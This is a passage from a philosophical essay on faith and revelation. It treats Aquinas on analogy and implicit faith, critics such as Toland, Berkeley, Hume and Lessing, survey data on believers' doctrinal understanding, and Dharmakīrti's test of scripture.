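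John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who wrote a generation after Aquinas, replied that a connection between senses is not enough. An argument is valid only if its key word keeps one sense throughout, and he concluded that "wise" must have some core of meaning that is exactly the same for God and for creatures. The sense of "wise" affects what can be concluded about God. One argument is that whoever is wise does not act at random, and God is wise, so God does not act at random. Another is that whoever is wise had to learn, and God is wise, so God had to learn. Aquinas would accept the first conclusion and reject the second, because he thought learning belongs only to the human way of being wise.

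But a believer can sort good inferences from bad ones in this way only if she already knows which features belong to wisdom itself and which to human wisdom. Aquinas works out which are which from his proofs that God does not change and has no parts. A believer who has never studied those proofs has to take the sorting on trust, along with the statement that God is wise. She then has a familiar word and knows some conclusions she may draw from it and some she may not. This is quite useful to her, even though it gives her no idea of what it is for God to be wise.

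### Words that God is said to have chosen

Philosophers who reason from the world to its cause could come to call God wise, but in Aquinas's view they could not come to call him Father and Son. The French Thomist Jacques Maritain, as O'Hara describes in *Gateways to Contemplation*, held that God chooses such words. Maritain wrote that in revelation God selects things and ideas from the human world which "God alone knows to be analogical signs" of what is hidden in him, and he called this "superanalogy". In ordinary analogy people take a word they use for creatures and extend it to God, whereas in superanalogy God makes the choice, knowing both sides of the comparison. Christians therefore don't reach the fatherhood of God by generalising from human fathers. As Rooney explains the idea, God makes the judgement that puts the human words together.

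A physics teacher does something similar when she tells a class that electricity runs through a wire like water through a pipe. Her pupils could not have chosen that comparison, because they know nothing yet about electricity. She knows about both, so they have good reason to think the comparison is apt. They can work out from it that a thinner wire carries less current, as a thinner pipe carries less water. But a pupil may also conclude that electricity will spill onto the floor if somebody cuts the wire, and he cannot tell from the comparison alone that this is wrong.

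Something like this happened with "Father" and "Son". A human father is older than his son. Arius, a priest in Alexandria in the early fourth century, held that the Son of God also had a beginning and that he "once was not". The Council of Nicaea condemned this in 325 and kept the words "Father" and "Son". Through superanalogy, if there is such a thing, a believer can be sure that the comparison is a good one, but she needs further statements to know where it stops. In practice, these come from the creeds and the people who teach them.

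### Joined to God "as to one unknown"

In the question before the one on names (also on New Advent), Aquinas says that people in this life cannot know what God is, even by revelation, and that faith joins them to him "as to one unknown". He adds that they still know God more fully than philosophers do, because revelation shows them more of God's effects, and better ones, and lets them say things about him that reason could not reach, such as that he is three and one.

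The theologian Denys Turner, writing in Church Life Journal, admits that the two halves of this sentence are hard to reconcile. He thinks the first half holds without qualification, and that faith takes the believer further into the darkness. A husband of many years knows his wife far better than a stranger on a bus does, and is also far more aware of how much about her he does not understand. Turner borrows a distinction from the French philosopher Gabriel Marcel, who said that a problem disappears once somebody solves it, whereas a mystery deepens as a person enters it. Turner concludes from this that the Trinity is not an additional piece of information about God.

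Marriage is a good comparison for how a believer's sense of God may deepen, but it does not support that conclusion. The husband knows his wife better partly because he has more information about her, such as her cousins' names and how she takes her coffee. If God is three persons, that is also information, and a philosopher with only his own arguments would lack it.

A closer parallel is a woman blind from birth. She can learn from other people that ripe tomatoes are red, that red is nearer to orange than to green, and that the sky sometimes turns red at sunset. She can reason correctly from these facts and catch a sighted friend in a mistake, but she does not learn what red looks like, however many facts she collects. Similarly, a believer could learn any number of truths about God without knowing what God is, and both halves of Aquinas's sentence would be true. He adds that faith is fixed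 on its object by the sight of the one the believer trusts, not by the believer's own. The blind woman likewise depends on people who can see for what she knows about red.

### Believing through other people

In New Advent's *Question 2. The act of faith*, Aquinas distinguishes what a person must believe explicitly, with the doctrine itself in mind, from what she may believe implicitly. Implicit faith means believing a doctrine one cannot state, by believing whatever a trusted source teaches. People must explicitly believe the articles of faith, which concern salvation directly. The Bible also contains many other statements, such as that Abraham had two sons. A person may believe these implicitly, by being ready to believe whatever scripture contains, until it becomes clear to her that scripture contains them.

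Suppose a woman remembers Isaac but has forgotten Ishmael, so she thinks Abraham had one son. On Aquinas's account, she still has implicit faith that he had two, provided she would change her mind if somebody showed her the passage. Her readiness to accept correction distinguishes her from someone who has merely never heard of Ishmael.

Aquinas says that since the coming of Christ, everyone, learned or simple, must believe explicitly in the Incarnation, the doctrine that the Son of God became a human being, and especially in whatever the whole Church celebrates and proclaims in public. They must also believe explicitly in the Trinity, because nobody can believe that the Son of God took flesh without believing that there is a Son. Before Christ, it was enough for ordinary people to believe these things "under a veil", by offering sacrifices whose meaning the learned understood. Aquinas also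 allows that some pagans may have been saved through implicit faith in a mediator, since they trusted God to rescue people in whatever way he chose.

Teachers have to know more than this and believe it more explicitly. Aquinas holds that revelation comes down by stages, from higher angels to lower ones, from angels to human beings, and from the learned to the simple. He quotes Pope Gregory the Great on a verse in Job in which oxen are ploughing and asses are feeding beside them. Gregory takes the oxen to stand for the learned and the asses for the simple, who should stay close to them. The arrangement also protects the simple. Aquinas says that nobody should examine them on subtle questions unless there is reason to suspect that heretics have misled them, and that they are not at fault if they hold something false through simplicity, without obstinacy.

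Aquinas also considers whether the faith of simple people is wrong if the learned who teach them are wrong. He replies that simple people believe through the learned only to the extent that the learned keep to what God has taught. A priest who strays does not damage the faith of parishioners who suppose that he believes rightly. This protects the parishioners' standing before God, but it gives them no way to notice that their priest has strayed.

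John Calvin's sixteenth-century *Institutes of the Christian Religion* rejected the idea that people could have faith while understanding nothing and handing their convictions over to the Church. Calvin thought medieval theologians had presented ignorance as a virtue. For him, faith consisted in knowledge, above all that God is merciful for Christ's sake. A story that circulated at the time illustrates the same complaint. A learned man asks a charcoal burner what he believes, and the charcoal burner says he believes what the Church believes. When the learned man asks what the Church believes, the charcoal burner says it believes what he does.

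Catholics reply that Calvin was describing an abuse. The Catholic Treasury Network, a site that paraphrases Aquinas, says that faith is not "a foggy or general acceptance of truth in bulk", since its essential articles are explicit and definite. The charcoal burner fails by that standard because he cannot name a single article. The two sides also disagree about what faith is. According to Pohle and Preuss's *Part II — Sanctifying Grace*, the Reformers reduced saving faith to a person's confidence in his own salvation, whereas the Council of Trent defined faith as accepting revealed truth on the authority of God. Someone can accept a body of truth as a whole without having examined each part, but it is harder to see how anyone could be confident of being saved without having that in mind.

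Calvin conceded that much remains implicit in every Christian's faith during this life, and that the disciples trusted Christ before they understood him. But he denied that mere submission to the Church counts as faith when the person knows nothing of Christ. Aquinas would have agreed on this point, since he required everyone to believe explicitly in the Incarnation.

"Believe" may be the wrong word for implicit faith. A man who signs a contract without reading clause 14 has committed himself to that clause, but it would be odd to say that he believes its contents. Implicit faith seems more like his signature than like an opinion. It is a real commitment, and may be a reasonable one, but we can't infer from it what the person understands.

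### The nonsense word and the word "force"

Nobody can meet the demand for explicit belief in the Trinity if the sentence that states the doctrine means nothing to human beings. The Irish freethinker John Toland argued in *Christianity Not Mysterious* (1696) that Christians should give up mysteries for this reason. Following John Locke's account of knowledge, he held that to believe a statement a person must have ideas that correspond to its words. He asked whether a man who had infallible assurance that something called "Blictri" existed, but no notion of what it was, could reasonably think himself wiser than his neighbours. If no idea corresponds to the word "person" in the creed, a Christian who believes in three persons is no better off than that man.

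Toland agreed with Aquinas that people don't fully understand even stones and plants, but he argued that if incomplete understanding made God a mystery, it would make a blade of grass a mystery too. He said we understand a thing well enough when we know the properties of it that concern us. He concluded that a doctrine either conveys ideas, in which case reason can judge it like any other claim, or conveys none, in which case there is nothing to believe. The Irish House of Commons had the book burned in 1697.

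Aquinas's account of analogy gives a partial answer. A believer can infer from the statement that the Father sent the Son that, for instance, the Father is not the Son, whereas she can infer nothing from the statement that Blictri exists. So she has some idea of what she is saying, even if it is a poor one. Leibniz, who knew Toland, similarly distinguished explaining a mystery well enough to believe it from comprehending how it is true.

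George Berkeley, later bishop of Cloyne, was bolder. In the seventh dialogue of *Alciphron* (1732), he denied that every meaningful word must stand for an idea. The freethinker Alciphron complains that he can find no clear idea for the word "grace". Another speaker, Euphranor, asks him to look for the idea of "force" in the same way. If Alciphron sets aside the moving body, its motion and the measurable effects, no idea of force remains. Yet mathematicians prove theorems about forces, and engineers use them to build machines. For example, if one rope pulls a crate east with a force of three units and another pulls it north with four, the combined pull is five units along the diagonal between them, since 3² + 4² = 5². Berkeley noticed that algebra has similar signs, such as the one for the square root of a negative number, which is useful in calculation even though nobody can picture such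 a quantity.

A word can be meaningful because people know how to use it. Berkeley thought that "grace" has such a use, because a person who believes in grace prays for it, relies on it and tries to live in a way that fits it. He said that a man may likewise believe the doctrine of the Trinity without forming any abstract idea of substance or personality, so long as the thought of a Creator, a Redeemer and a Sanctifier produces love, hope, gratitude and obedience in him.

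This does refute the charge that the word "Trinity" is as empty as "Blictri". Christians follow rules when they use it. They baptise in three names, correct anyone who talks of three Gods, and don't say that the Father died on the cross. Turner, in Church Life Journal, describes Aquinas's technical chapters on the Trinity as "a kind of textbook of theological grammar", meant to keep people from going wrong when they speak of God. A child can learn the grammar of a language well without a theory that explains it, and a believer might learn to speak of the Trinity in the same way.

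Berkeley's comparison with force supports no more than this, because a word can have an established use and still stand for nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire and rust by "phlogiston", a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. They understood each other when they used the word, but the substance didn't exist. Physicists also trust the rule for combining forces because they can hang weights over pulleys and see whether the ropes settle where it predicts. Grace can't be tested this way, because a believer may credit grace when a man keeps his temper and say that he resisted it when he doesn't.

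Berkeley's example raises another problem for him. In *De Motu* (1721), an essay on motion, he had argued that forces are devices for calculating, not real things in bodies. If grace is like force in that respect, it is a helpful way of talking, and few Christians would accept that. Aquinas's complaint against Maimonides also applies here, because people who say that God is three persons mean to say something about God, not only to guide their own gratitude and obedience. The way believers use these words explains how they can speak sensibly with so little in their minds, but not whether what they say is true.

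### What people have in mind when they speak of God

Psychologists have studied how believers think about God when they are not reciting doctrine. *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996) reports three experiments with American university students. On a questionnaire, the students mostly described an abstract God who knows everything, is not in any one place and can attend to any number of things at once. The researchers also gave them short stories and then asked whether particular statements had been in them. In one story, a boy whose leg is trapped between rocks in a river prays for help while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and God soon moves a rock and frees him. Students often wrongly remembered that God had finished answering the first prayer before turning to the boy. They had given God the limits of a busy human being, without noticing that this contradicted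 their questionnaire answers. These errors became less common when the researchers first made students think about their stated beliefs.

In *Cognitive Constraints on Hindu Concepts of the Divine*, Barrett (1998) found much the same pattern among Hindus in northern India. In *Core Intuitions About Persons Coexist and Interfere With Acquired Christian Beliefs About God*, Michael Barlev and colleagues (2017) asked Christians to judge statements about God as quickly as they could, a method that did not depend on stories. Participants were slower and made more mistakes when Christian teaching conflicted with what is true of ordinary persons than when the two agreed.

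The story about the boy describes God as doing one thing and then, "before long", another, so a reader who fills in the sequence may be following the author's hints. The speed test is better evidence because it has no plot that could mislead readers. It suggests that people who learn that God is everywhere keep their everyday idea of a person and correct it when they have time to think.

The experimental results fit Aquinas's view that people take all their words for God from creatures and can only represent God in the way creatures exist. A believer who imagines God turning from one prayer to the next, and who says on reflection that God does not work like that, is doing what Aquinas thought she must. But the experiments also suggest that this correction takes effort, and that she may not make it when she is tired or frightened, as many people are when they pray.

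In the 2022 *State of Theology*, a survey of about 3,000 American adults by Ligonier Ministries and Lifeway Research, nearly all the evangelicals agreed that there is one true God in three persons. Yet 73 per cent of them also agreed that Jesus is "the first and greatest being created by God", which is close to what Arius taught. At least two-thirds must therefore have agreed with both statements. Small changes of wording alter answers about doctrine a great deal, and people tend to agree with pious-sounding statements. Some may also have been thinking of the New Testament, which calls Christ the firstborn of all creation. Even so, anyone who understood what the doctrine rules out would have paused at the word "created", so many of these evangelicals knew the formula without knowing how to apply it.

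The Catholic Church teaches that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ in the Eucharist. When the Pew Research Center (2019) asked American Catholics what they personally believed, 31 per cent said that the bread and wine actually become Christ's body and blood, and 69 per cent said that they are symbols. Among those who went to Mass every week, 63 per cent said that the change actually happens. The Center for Applied Research in the Apostolate, a Catholic research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed Catholics in 2022 using wording about whether Christ is "truly present", and found that 64 per cent believed this.

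The gap between 31 and 64 per cent probably comes more from the wording of the questions than from the three years between the surveys. "Actually become" may sound like a claim about chemistry, which the Church does not make, since it teaches that the appearances of bread and wine remain. "Symbols" may attract people who rightly think that a sacrament is a sign and don't notice that the word here means only a sign. Even a Lutheran, who believes that the bread is still bread, could accept "truly present in the bread and wine". A Catholic with a vague sense that Christ is there could honestly give the symbolic answer to Pew and the believing answer to the other survey.

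Pew also asked Catholics what the Church teaches, which bears on implicit faith. Of all those surveyed, 43 per cent believed that the bread and wine are symbols and thought that the Church taught this. They meant to believe with the Church but were mistaken about its teaching. Aquinas would not blame them if they would accept correction, although he might well blame their teachers, since the whole Church celebrates the Eucharist in public. Another 28 per cent knew the teaching and believed it, while 22 per cent knew it and rejected it, which is more than four in ten of those who knew it. The people who were mistaken might respond differently if corrected, but these figures make it risky to assume that they already believe the doctrine implicitly.

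## How a claimed revelation is tested

A mathematician does not need to know who sent her a proof, because she or a computer can check every line. Nobody can check the doctrine of the Trinity this way, so a doubter has to examine the messenger instead. In a footnote to Aquinas's *That the Truths which we confess concerning God fall under two Modes*, the English translator says that "the whole difficulty of faith" lies in whether God revealed the doctrine.

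Theologians use the term "motives of credibility" for the outward signs that support a claim of revelation. The usual ones are miracles, fulfilled prophecies and the growth of the Church. Fideists may refuse to look for any, but most defenders of a revelation have thought that its messengers need credentials.

### What a wonder shows

In the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas tries only to show that people who accept truths beyond reason are not foolish. He cites the cure of diseases, the raising of the dead and, as something more wonderful still, simple people who gained wisdom and eloquence in an instant. He adds that countless people, including some of the wisest, accepted a faith that restrained their pleasures and taught them to despise possessions. They did so under persecution, and nobody forced or bribed them. He argues that miracles must have moved them, because it would be more wonderful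 than any miracle if the world had come to believe such things without miracles.

The argument is clever because it starts from something a reader can still observe. A great many people became Christians, whether or not the resurrection happened. But the argument works only if ordinary causes could not have produced the same result. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark supposed that there were a thousand Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40 per cent every ten years. By 350 there would have been almost 34 million, about half the population of the Roman Empire. Stark pointed out that the Mormons had grown at a similar rate, largely because converts brought in their friends and relatives. His starting figure is a guess, but the calculation shows that steady growth like the Mormons' would have been enough.

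Aquinas contrasts the Christian case with Islam, which he says spread by arms and offered no miracles. Muslim theologians reply that the Qur'an is itself a miracle because, they hold, nobody has met its challenge to compose a single chapter like it. This sign can still be examined today, but judging it requires excellent Arabic, so most people have to rely on the judgement of others.

If a wonder really happened and the audience saw it, it shows that the messenger has some power or knowledge they lack. In 1504 Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica, and the islanders had grown tired of feeding his crew. According to his son's biography, he knew from an almanac that an eclipse of the moon was due, so he told them that his God would darken it in anger. The moon went dark, and they brought food. They correctly concluded that Columbus knew something they did not, but they mistook his knowledge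 of the eclipse for knowledge of God's intentions.

Aquinas tries to exclude such cases by requiring works beyond "all natural powers", which a conjuror or a man with an almanac cannot do. But to apply this rule, an audience would have to know everything that nature can do, and the islanders did not even know what was in the almanac. Raising a dead person is a much better candidate than an eclipse, which is presumably why Aquinas lists it.

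The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) raised a different doubt in *Deliverance from Error*. If a man claimed that three is more than ten and turned a stick into a snake to prove it, al-Ghazali would wonder how the man did it but would still believe that ten is more than three. The feat has no bearing on the claim. A wonder supports a doctrine only if the audience accepts a further premise, such as that only God could have performed it and that God would not give such power to a liar.

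### The test of the prophet

Deuteronomy 18, in the Hebrew Bible, gives a test for prophecy that people can apply without any theory of nature. It tells the Israelites that if a prophet speaks in God's name and what he predicts does not happen, the message did not come from God, and they need not fear the prophet.

Checking predictions can expose a false prophet, but it cannot prove that a prophet is genuine. If God never errs, a failed prediction cannot have come from him. A successful one might have, but it might also have come from luck, shrewd judgement or an almanac. A success is stronger evidence the less likely it was to happen anyway. Correctly predicting winter rain in Jerusalem does nothing to support a prophet's claim, because rain is expected there, whereas correctly predicting the day and hour of an earthquake would support it considerably.

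The number of prophets matters too. A swindler could write to 1,024 investors, telling half of them that a certain share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he does the same with the 512 who received the correct prediction. After ten weeks, one investor has received ten correct predictions in a row and may well hand over his savings. The same thing can happen in religious history without anyone intending fraud. If people remember the prophets who were right and forget the rest, the remembered ones will look remarkable.

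The test is also difficult to apply in practice. In the Book of Jeremiah, the prophet Hananiah announces that God will break the power of Babylon within two years, and Jeremiah says that he is lying. The people of Jerusalem had to decide at once whether to submit to Babylon, but they would have to wait two years to see whether Hananiah was right. Prophecies may also have unstated conditions. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, but they repented and God spared them. Maimonides accordingly ruled in his legal code, the *Mishneh Torah*, that an unfulfilled threat does not prove a prophet false, because God may relent, but an unfulfilled promise of good does. This rule accounts for Jonah, but it also means that the test can rarely expose a false prophet who predicts disaster.

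Deuteronomy 13 deals with the opposite case, in which a prophet's sign comes about and he then invites the people to worship other gods. They must not listen, because God is testing whether they love him. A successful sign therefore does not justify every message. This rule is sensible, since it stops a skilled trickster from overturning everything the community believes. But it also undermines the premise that al-Ghazali's example showed to be necessary, because if God sometimes lets a false prophet work a wonder, a wonder alone cannot show that God endorses the speaker.

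The Israelites could apply this rule because they already had a revelation to compare with the new message, but the first revelation cannot be tested this way. Maimonides saw this problem. He held that Israel believed Moses because they had stood at Mount Sinai and heard God speak to him, not because of his signs, since anyone who believes because of a sign may still suspect sorcery. Judah Halevi, an earlier Jewish philosopher, stressed in the *Kuzari* that 600,000 men were present, too many to deceive. That would be impressive evidence for someone who was there. But later readers know the number only from the text whose origin is in question, and a nation's stories about its beginnings can grow over generations without anyone setting out to invent them.

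### How firm belief in the messenger can be

Locke says in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that whatever God has revealed is certainly true, but that reason must judge whether God has revealed it. A person can therefore be no more sure that a message is true than she is that it came from God. This limit applies to every one of these tests. The earlier calculation with *s*, the probability that God said a thing, is a modern version of the same point.

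Locke distinguishes original revelation, which God makes directly to a person's mind, from traditional revelation, which other people pass on in words. He compares Noah, who saw the flood, with someone who reads about it in Genesis. The reader can see the words in the book, but he did not see Moses write them, so he is less sure that they are a revelation than he is of what he sees. He also has to judge what the words mean.

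Such doubts accumulate, even when each one is small. Suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure that the prophet was not deceived. If he was not, she is 95 per cent sure that he reported the message honestly. If he did, she is equally sure that the copyists preserved it, and if they did, that she understands it correctly. Her confidence that she has the message God sent should then be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 per cent.

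Rooney takes Aquinas to hold that a believer believes God whether she receives a mystery from Christ in person, in a vision, from a book or from a missionary. That may be right about whom she believes, just as a man who reads his mother's letter believes his mother and not the postman. But it does not make the chain of transmission reliable, because a forged letter can also arrive by post.

The limit leaves room for faith. Locke insists that a revelation must prevail over "the probable conjectures of reason" when a person is satisfied that it comes from one who cannot err. He also accepts that some truths, such as the resurrection of the dead, are above reason and belong purely to faith. But he denies that faith can settle where a book came from. If a believer says she accepts on faith that a book is inspired, he asks where God revealed that. Either there is another revelation, about which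 the same question arises, or she must rely on reason.

Locke added a chapter called "Of Enthusiasm" to the *Essay* in 1700, aimed at people who felt sure that God spoke within them. He complained that they argued in a circle, since they took a thought for a revelation because they believed it firmly, and believed it firmly because they took it for a revelation. He did not deny that God can enlighten a mind directly, but he noted that God spoke to Moses from the burning bush and then turned his staff into a snake as a further sign, and that Gideon asked for signs before he would act. Strong conviction is evidence about the person who has it, so she needs something else to show that it comes from God.

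### Weighing a report of a miracle

David Hume argued in section X of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people who hear of a miracle they did not see should consider whether it is less likely that the miracle happened or that the report is false, and reject the less likely one. A miracle, as he defines it, breaks a law of nature, and people accept laws of nature because all their experience supports them. Lies and honest mistakes, however, are common. He concluded that testimony could establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

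Bayes' rule, applied earlier to the peasant's odds, makes the comparison exact. Suppose a doubter puts the odds that a particular dead man returned to life at one to a million. A witness would certainly report the return if it happened, and there is one chance in a thousand that he would report it through deceit or confusion if it did not. The ratio of these chances is a thousand, so his report raises the odds a thousandfold, to one to a thousand. The doubter should still think the man almost certainly did not return to life.

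Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, replied to Hume in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837) that enough independent witnesses will outweigh any improbability. With the numbers above, a second witness makes the odds even, and a third makes them a thousand to one in favour. Hume cannot rule this out in advance, and perhaps he did not mean to. He says that if writers in every language agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days from the first of January 1600, he would accept it and look for the cause.

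The difficulty is that the witnesses may not be independent. If three friends of the dead man grieve together, hope for the same thing and talk to each other before anyone else, a mistake by the first makes the others much more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose the first witness multiplies the odds by 1,000, but each of the other two only triples them. Together they multiply the odds by 1,000 × 3 × 3 = 9,000, which leaves the probability of the miracle just under 1 per cent. A historian who wants to use Babbage's argument therefore has to show that the witnesses did not influence one another, which is hard after many centuries.

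The starting odds matter just as much. Someone who already thinks that God exists and would have a reason to raise this particular man might start from one in a thousand, and a single witness would then bring her to about even odds. Aquinas intends to argue for God's existence before he defends the mysteries, which is the right order by this reasoning. The same report can also reasonably persuade a theist and leave an atheist unmoved, so miracles are not always enough to persuade on their own.

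Hume also argues that the miracles of rival religions cancel one another, because each supports a system that excludes the rest. This is less convincing, because two wonders could both have happened, and Deuteronomy 13 warns of false prophets who produce them. But the two wonders could not both prove that their messengers spoke for God. Hume's argument is therefore stronger against inferring the doctrine from the wonder than against the wonder itself.

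### Lessing's ditch

Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, a German playwright and critic, was willing to grant the reports of Christ's miracles but could not submit his intellect to Christ because of them. His first objection, in *On the Proof of the Spirit and of Power* (1777), was that he had only reports. He said he would gladly have submitted if he had seen Christ heal the sick, but miracles no longer happened in the eighteenth century, and a report of a miracle does not have the force of seeing one. Aquinas would have disputed that miracles had ceased, since he believed that God still worked them through the saints.

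Lessing's other complaint, which does not depend on the passage of time, is that accidental truths of history can never prove necessary truths of reason. He had no historical objection to the claim that Christ rose from the dead, but he could not see why this obliged him to believe that God has a Son who shares his essence. The resurrection is an event that might not have occurred, while the doctrine concerns what God is and must always be. Lessing called the gap between these two kinds of truth an "ugly, broad ditch" that he could not cross, however often he had tried to jump.

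As a general rule, this is too strong. Most people who believe Fermat's last theorem, that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two such cubes, and likewise for all higher powers, have never read the proof. They have heard that Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s and that other mathematicians checked his work. They therefore believe a necessary truth on the strength of accidental truths of history. A report of what a well-informed person said can be good evidence for anything he knows.

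A report that Andrew Wiles had walked on water would not be evidence for Fermat's Last Theorem. The historical fact has to show that the speaker knows the subject, and Lessing could fairly say that a resurrection shows power over death but does not obviously show knowledge of the inner life of God. A Christian can reply that God raised Christ to endorse what he taught. That may be so, but it is an interpretation of the event, and anyone who relies on it must defend it separately. The gap between the historical fact and the doctrine is narrower than Lessing thought, but crossing it requires the premise that God does not vouch for falsehood.

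### A record on matters people can check

Buddhist philosophers in India tested scripture by its record on other subjects rather than by miracles. Hayes (2009) explains in *Can human beings receive knowledge from non-human sources* that Indian schools generally agreed that human authors are fallible. The Mīmāṃsā school concluded that the Vedas, the ancient scriptures of the Brahmins, were reliable because they had no author at all. The Nyāya school attributed them to an all-knowing God. Dignāga, who wrote around the year 500, and Dharmakīrti, who developed his theory a century or so later, accepted neither view. They recognised only perception and inference as sources of new knowledge, and they regarded the Buddha as a human teacher. Dharmakīrti also objected to the Mīmāṃsā view that a text without an author would be unintelligible, because nobody would have meant anything by its words.

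Tillemans, in *Scripture, Logic, Language* (1999), explains how the two philosophers still allowed appeals to scripture. They divided objects into three kinds. People can perceive the first kind, such as vases and colours. They cannot perceive the second, such as the impermanence of things, but can prove it by inference. The third kind, such as the heavens and the detailed workings of karma, is "radically inaccessible", since people can neither perceive nor infer it. A Buddhist may appeal to scripture only for this third kind.

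Even then, the scripture must pass three checks, which Tibetan scholars later called the threefold analysis:

1. Perception does not refute what it teaches about things people can perceive.
2. Ordinary inference does not refute what it teaches about things people can infer.
3. What it teaches about inaccessible things is free from contradiction.

Perception would refute a scripture that taught that fire is cold. Inference would, in Dharmakīrti's opinion, refute one that taught that an everlasting soul exists. A scripture would contradict itself if it promised a good rebirth for an act in one chapter and a bad rebirth for the same act in another. If a scripture passes these tests, a reader may infer from its accuracy about what he can check that it is also right about what he cannot. Tillemans points out that this is an argument from experience, like trusting a dealer who has always been honest,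 and not merely a rule that scripture must avoid refutation.

Dharmakīrti offers a second version that rests only on the central teaching, the four noble truths: life involves suffering, craving causes it, it can end, and there is a path to its end. He thought that people could establish these by reasoning, and that someone who was right about what mattered most deserved belief about the rest. An earlier Buddhist, Āryadeva, had argued in the same way from the Buddha's doctrine of emptiness. He also argued that rival teachers who were wrong about things people can work out should not be trusted on things people cannot.

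Dharmakīrti restricts scripture to inaccessible matters, whereas Aquinas thought it kind of God to reveal even what philosophers could prove. For Dharmakīrti, citing scripture on a provable matter is an error in method, and people do no wrong by rejecting their own school's scriptures if reasoning contradicts them. People who never use a text to answer checkable questions can test it fairly on those questions. If they had bent their observations to fit the text, its good record would not be evidence that it is reliable.

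### From what can be checked to what cannot

Suppose a guide tells a visitor fifty facts about an old town's streets and churches, and she confirms every one in the library. He then tells her what the town's founder was thinking on the night before he died. Should the fifty confirmed facts make her believe this too?

The guide may know the town's buildings and also have some special source for the founder's thoughts, or he may know the buildings and invent the rest. She would expect fifty correct answers out of fifty in either case, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is one, and her fifty checks don't help her decide between the two. They do rule out a guide who is careless about everything.

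A record of correct answers that people can check supports answers they cannot check when the same method produces both. Suppose a surveyor measures the widths of ten fields, and a farmer paces them out and finds him right. If the surveyor then uses the same instrument to measure a river that nobody can cross, the farmer has good reason to accept the figure. The Buddhist argument therefore needs some reason to think that the Buddha learned about karma in the same way that he learned about suffering. Hayes describes traditional accounts that supply one, in which the Buddha, in deep meditation, recalled his past lives, watched beings die and be reborn according to their conduct, and then turned his mind to the four noble truths. But these accounts are themselves part of the scriptures, and readers cannot check what they describe.

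Dharmakīrti did not think he had given a full proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011), he held that people rely on scripture about inaccessible things because they have no other means, that it is always fallible, and that it "has no claim to certainty". His commentator Śākyabuddhi added that scripture is indispensable for anyone who wants to set out on the spiritual path, but that it is not grounded in objective facts. A Buddhist who followed Dharmakīrti would therefore believe scripture with some fear of being wrong, whereas Aquinas required a believer to hold the mysteries without any.

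*Beyond Reasonable Doubt* (Eltschinger, 2020) explains an argument for acting on such a source, which compares the believer to a farmer. Farmers sow although drought or storms may ruin the crop, because they know that seeds of this kind usually grow. Śākyabuddhi concluded that a person who insisted on certainty before acting would be irrational. This is a good defence of acting in doubt, but farmers have seen earlier crops succeed, while nobody can point to a heaven that somebody reached by following the instructions. Several scriptures may also give incompatible instructions, and a person cannot follow them all.

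Hayes doubts that even the checkable part of the test is as independent as it looks. Dharmakīrti knew that repeated thought can make unreal things vivid, as when a frightened person sees thieves who are not there. He also observed that when an ascetic, a lecher and a dog look at the same woman, the ascetic may see a corpse, the lecher an object of desire and the dog a meal. Each view serves the viewer's purpose, so usefulness cannot decide which is accurate. If a meditator trains himself for years to see the world as Buddhists describe it and then reports that the description is right, his training may explain the report. Hayes concludes that Dharmakīrti ends in "a disappointing return to dogmatism", because Dharmakīrti counts only experiences that agree with Buddhist doctrine. This criticism seems fair for the trained meditator but less so for the first noble truth, since people with no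 such training also notice that they suffer.

These tests may demand too much of a messenger. Kojonen (2025), in *Trusting in Science and Religion*, cites Augustine's remark that people depend on others even to know who their parents are. Scientists, too, accept most of their colleagues' results without repeating the work. Some philosophers hold that a person needs positive reasons to trust a speaker. Others reply that nobody could collect such reasons without already trusting someone, so people must start from trust and need a reason to doubt. On that view, it could be rational to believe religious testimony unless something counts against it.

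Petteri Nieminen and colleagues object that other researchers can in principle check a scientist's report, while many religious claims allow no such check. Kojonen rightly replies that this does not make all unchecked testimony worthless. But trusting people before checking what they say works best when they agree. A child whose relatives all name the same woman as his mother does not need to investigate. If two women each claimed to be his mother, a general readiness to trust people would not tell him which to believe. Anyone who knows of more than one claimed revelation is in the same position.

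### Recognising a voice for the first time

Rooney identifies a problem that no list of credentials fully solves. To decide whether a message is from God, a convert needs to know things such as what God is like in himself and what he would want to tell her, but these are what the message itself tells her. Philosophy can help her reject some messages, such as one that gives God a body, but it cannot confirm that the speaker is God.

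People usually escape circles like this with an independent sign. A woman who has never met her half-brother cannot recognise his voice on the telephone, but if she knows the name on the back of a photograph their father kept, she can ask him for it. Miracles and prophecies might serve as such signs for a revelation, and Aquinas thinks they give good grounds for belief. But the demons have those grounds too, and he does not think inference from signs is enough for faith.

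Aquinas's answer is grace, which, on Rooney's reading, lets the believer perceive that God is speaking without working it out from a prior description of God. Similarly, a wife recognises her husband's step on the stairs without comparing it with a list of his characteristics. She can do this because she has heard it many times, and grace is supposed to give the convert the same kind of recognition directly. If God does this, the reasoning is no longer circular, because the convert does not need the content of the message to identify its author.

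Locke's objection to the enthusiasts applies here too, since someone who only imagines this perception may feel just as certain as someone who has it. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher who defends a view close to Aquinas's, replies in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) that people cannot prove that even their ordinary faculties, such as eyesight, are reliable without using them. He argues that if God exists and prompts this belief in the way Christians describe, it can amount to knowledge, even though the believer cannot prove that God prompts it.

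That reply shows that if her religion is true, she may know, but it doesn't help someone trying to find out whether it is true. Eyesight is also easier to check than Plantinga's comparison suggests, because people who look at the same table mostly describe the same table, and a blind man can confirm by touch that it is there. People who report an inner assurance from God often disagree about what he has said. A Muslim who feels certain that God has no son and a Christian who feels certain that he has one can each explain the other's certainty as a mistake, and neither can settle the matter by appealing to inner assurance.

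## Faith seeking understanding: reasoning from truths already given

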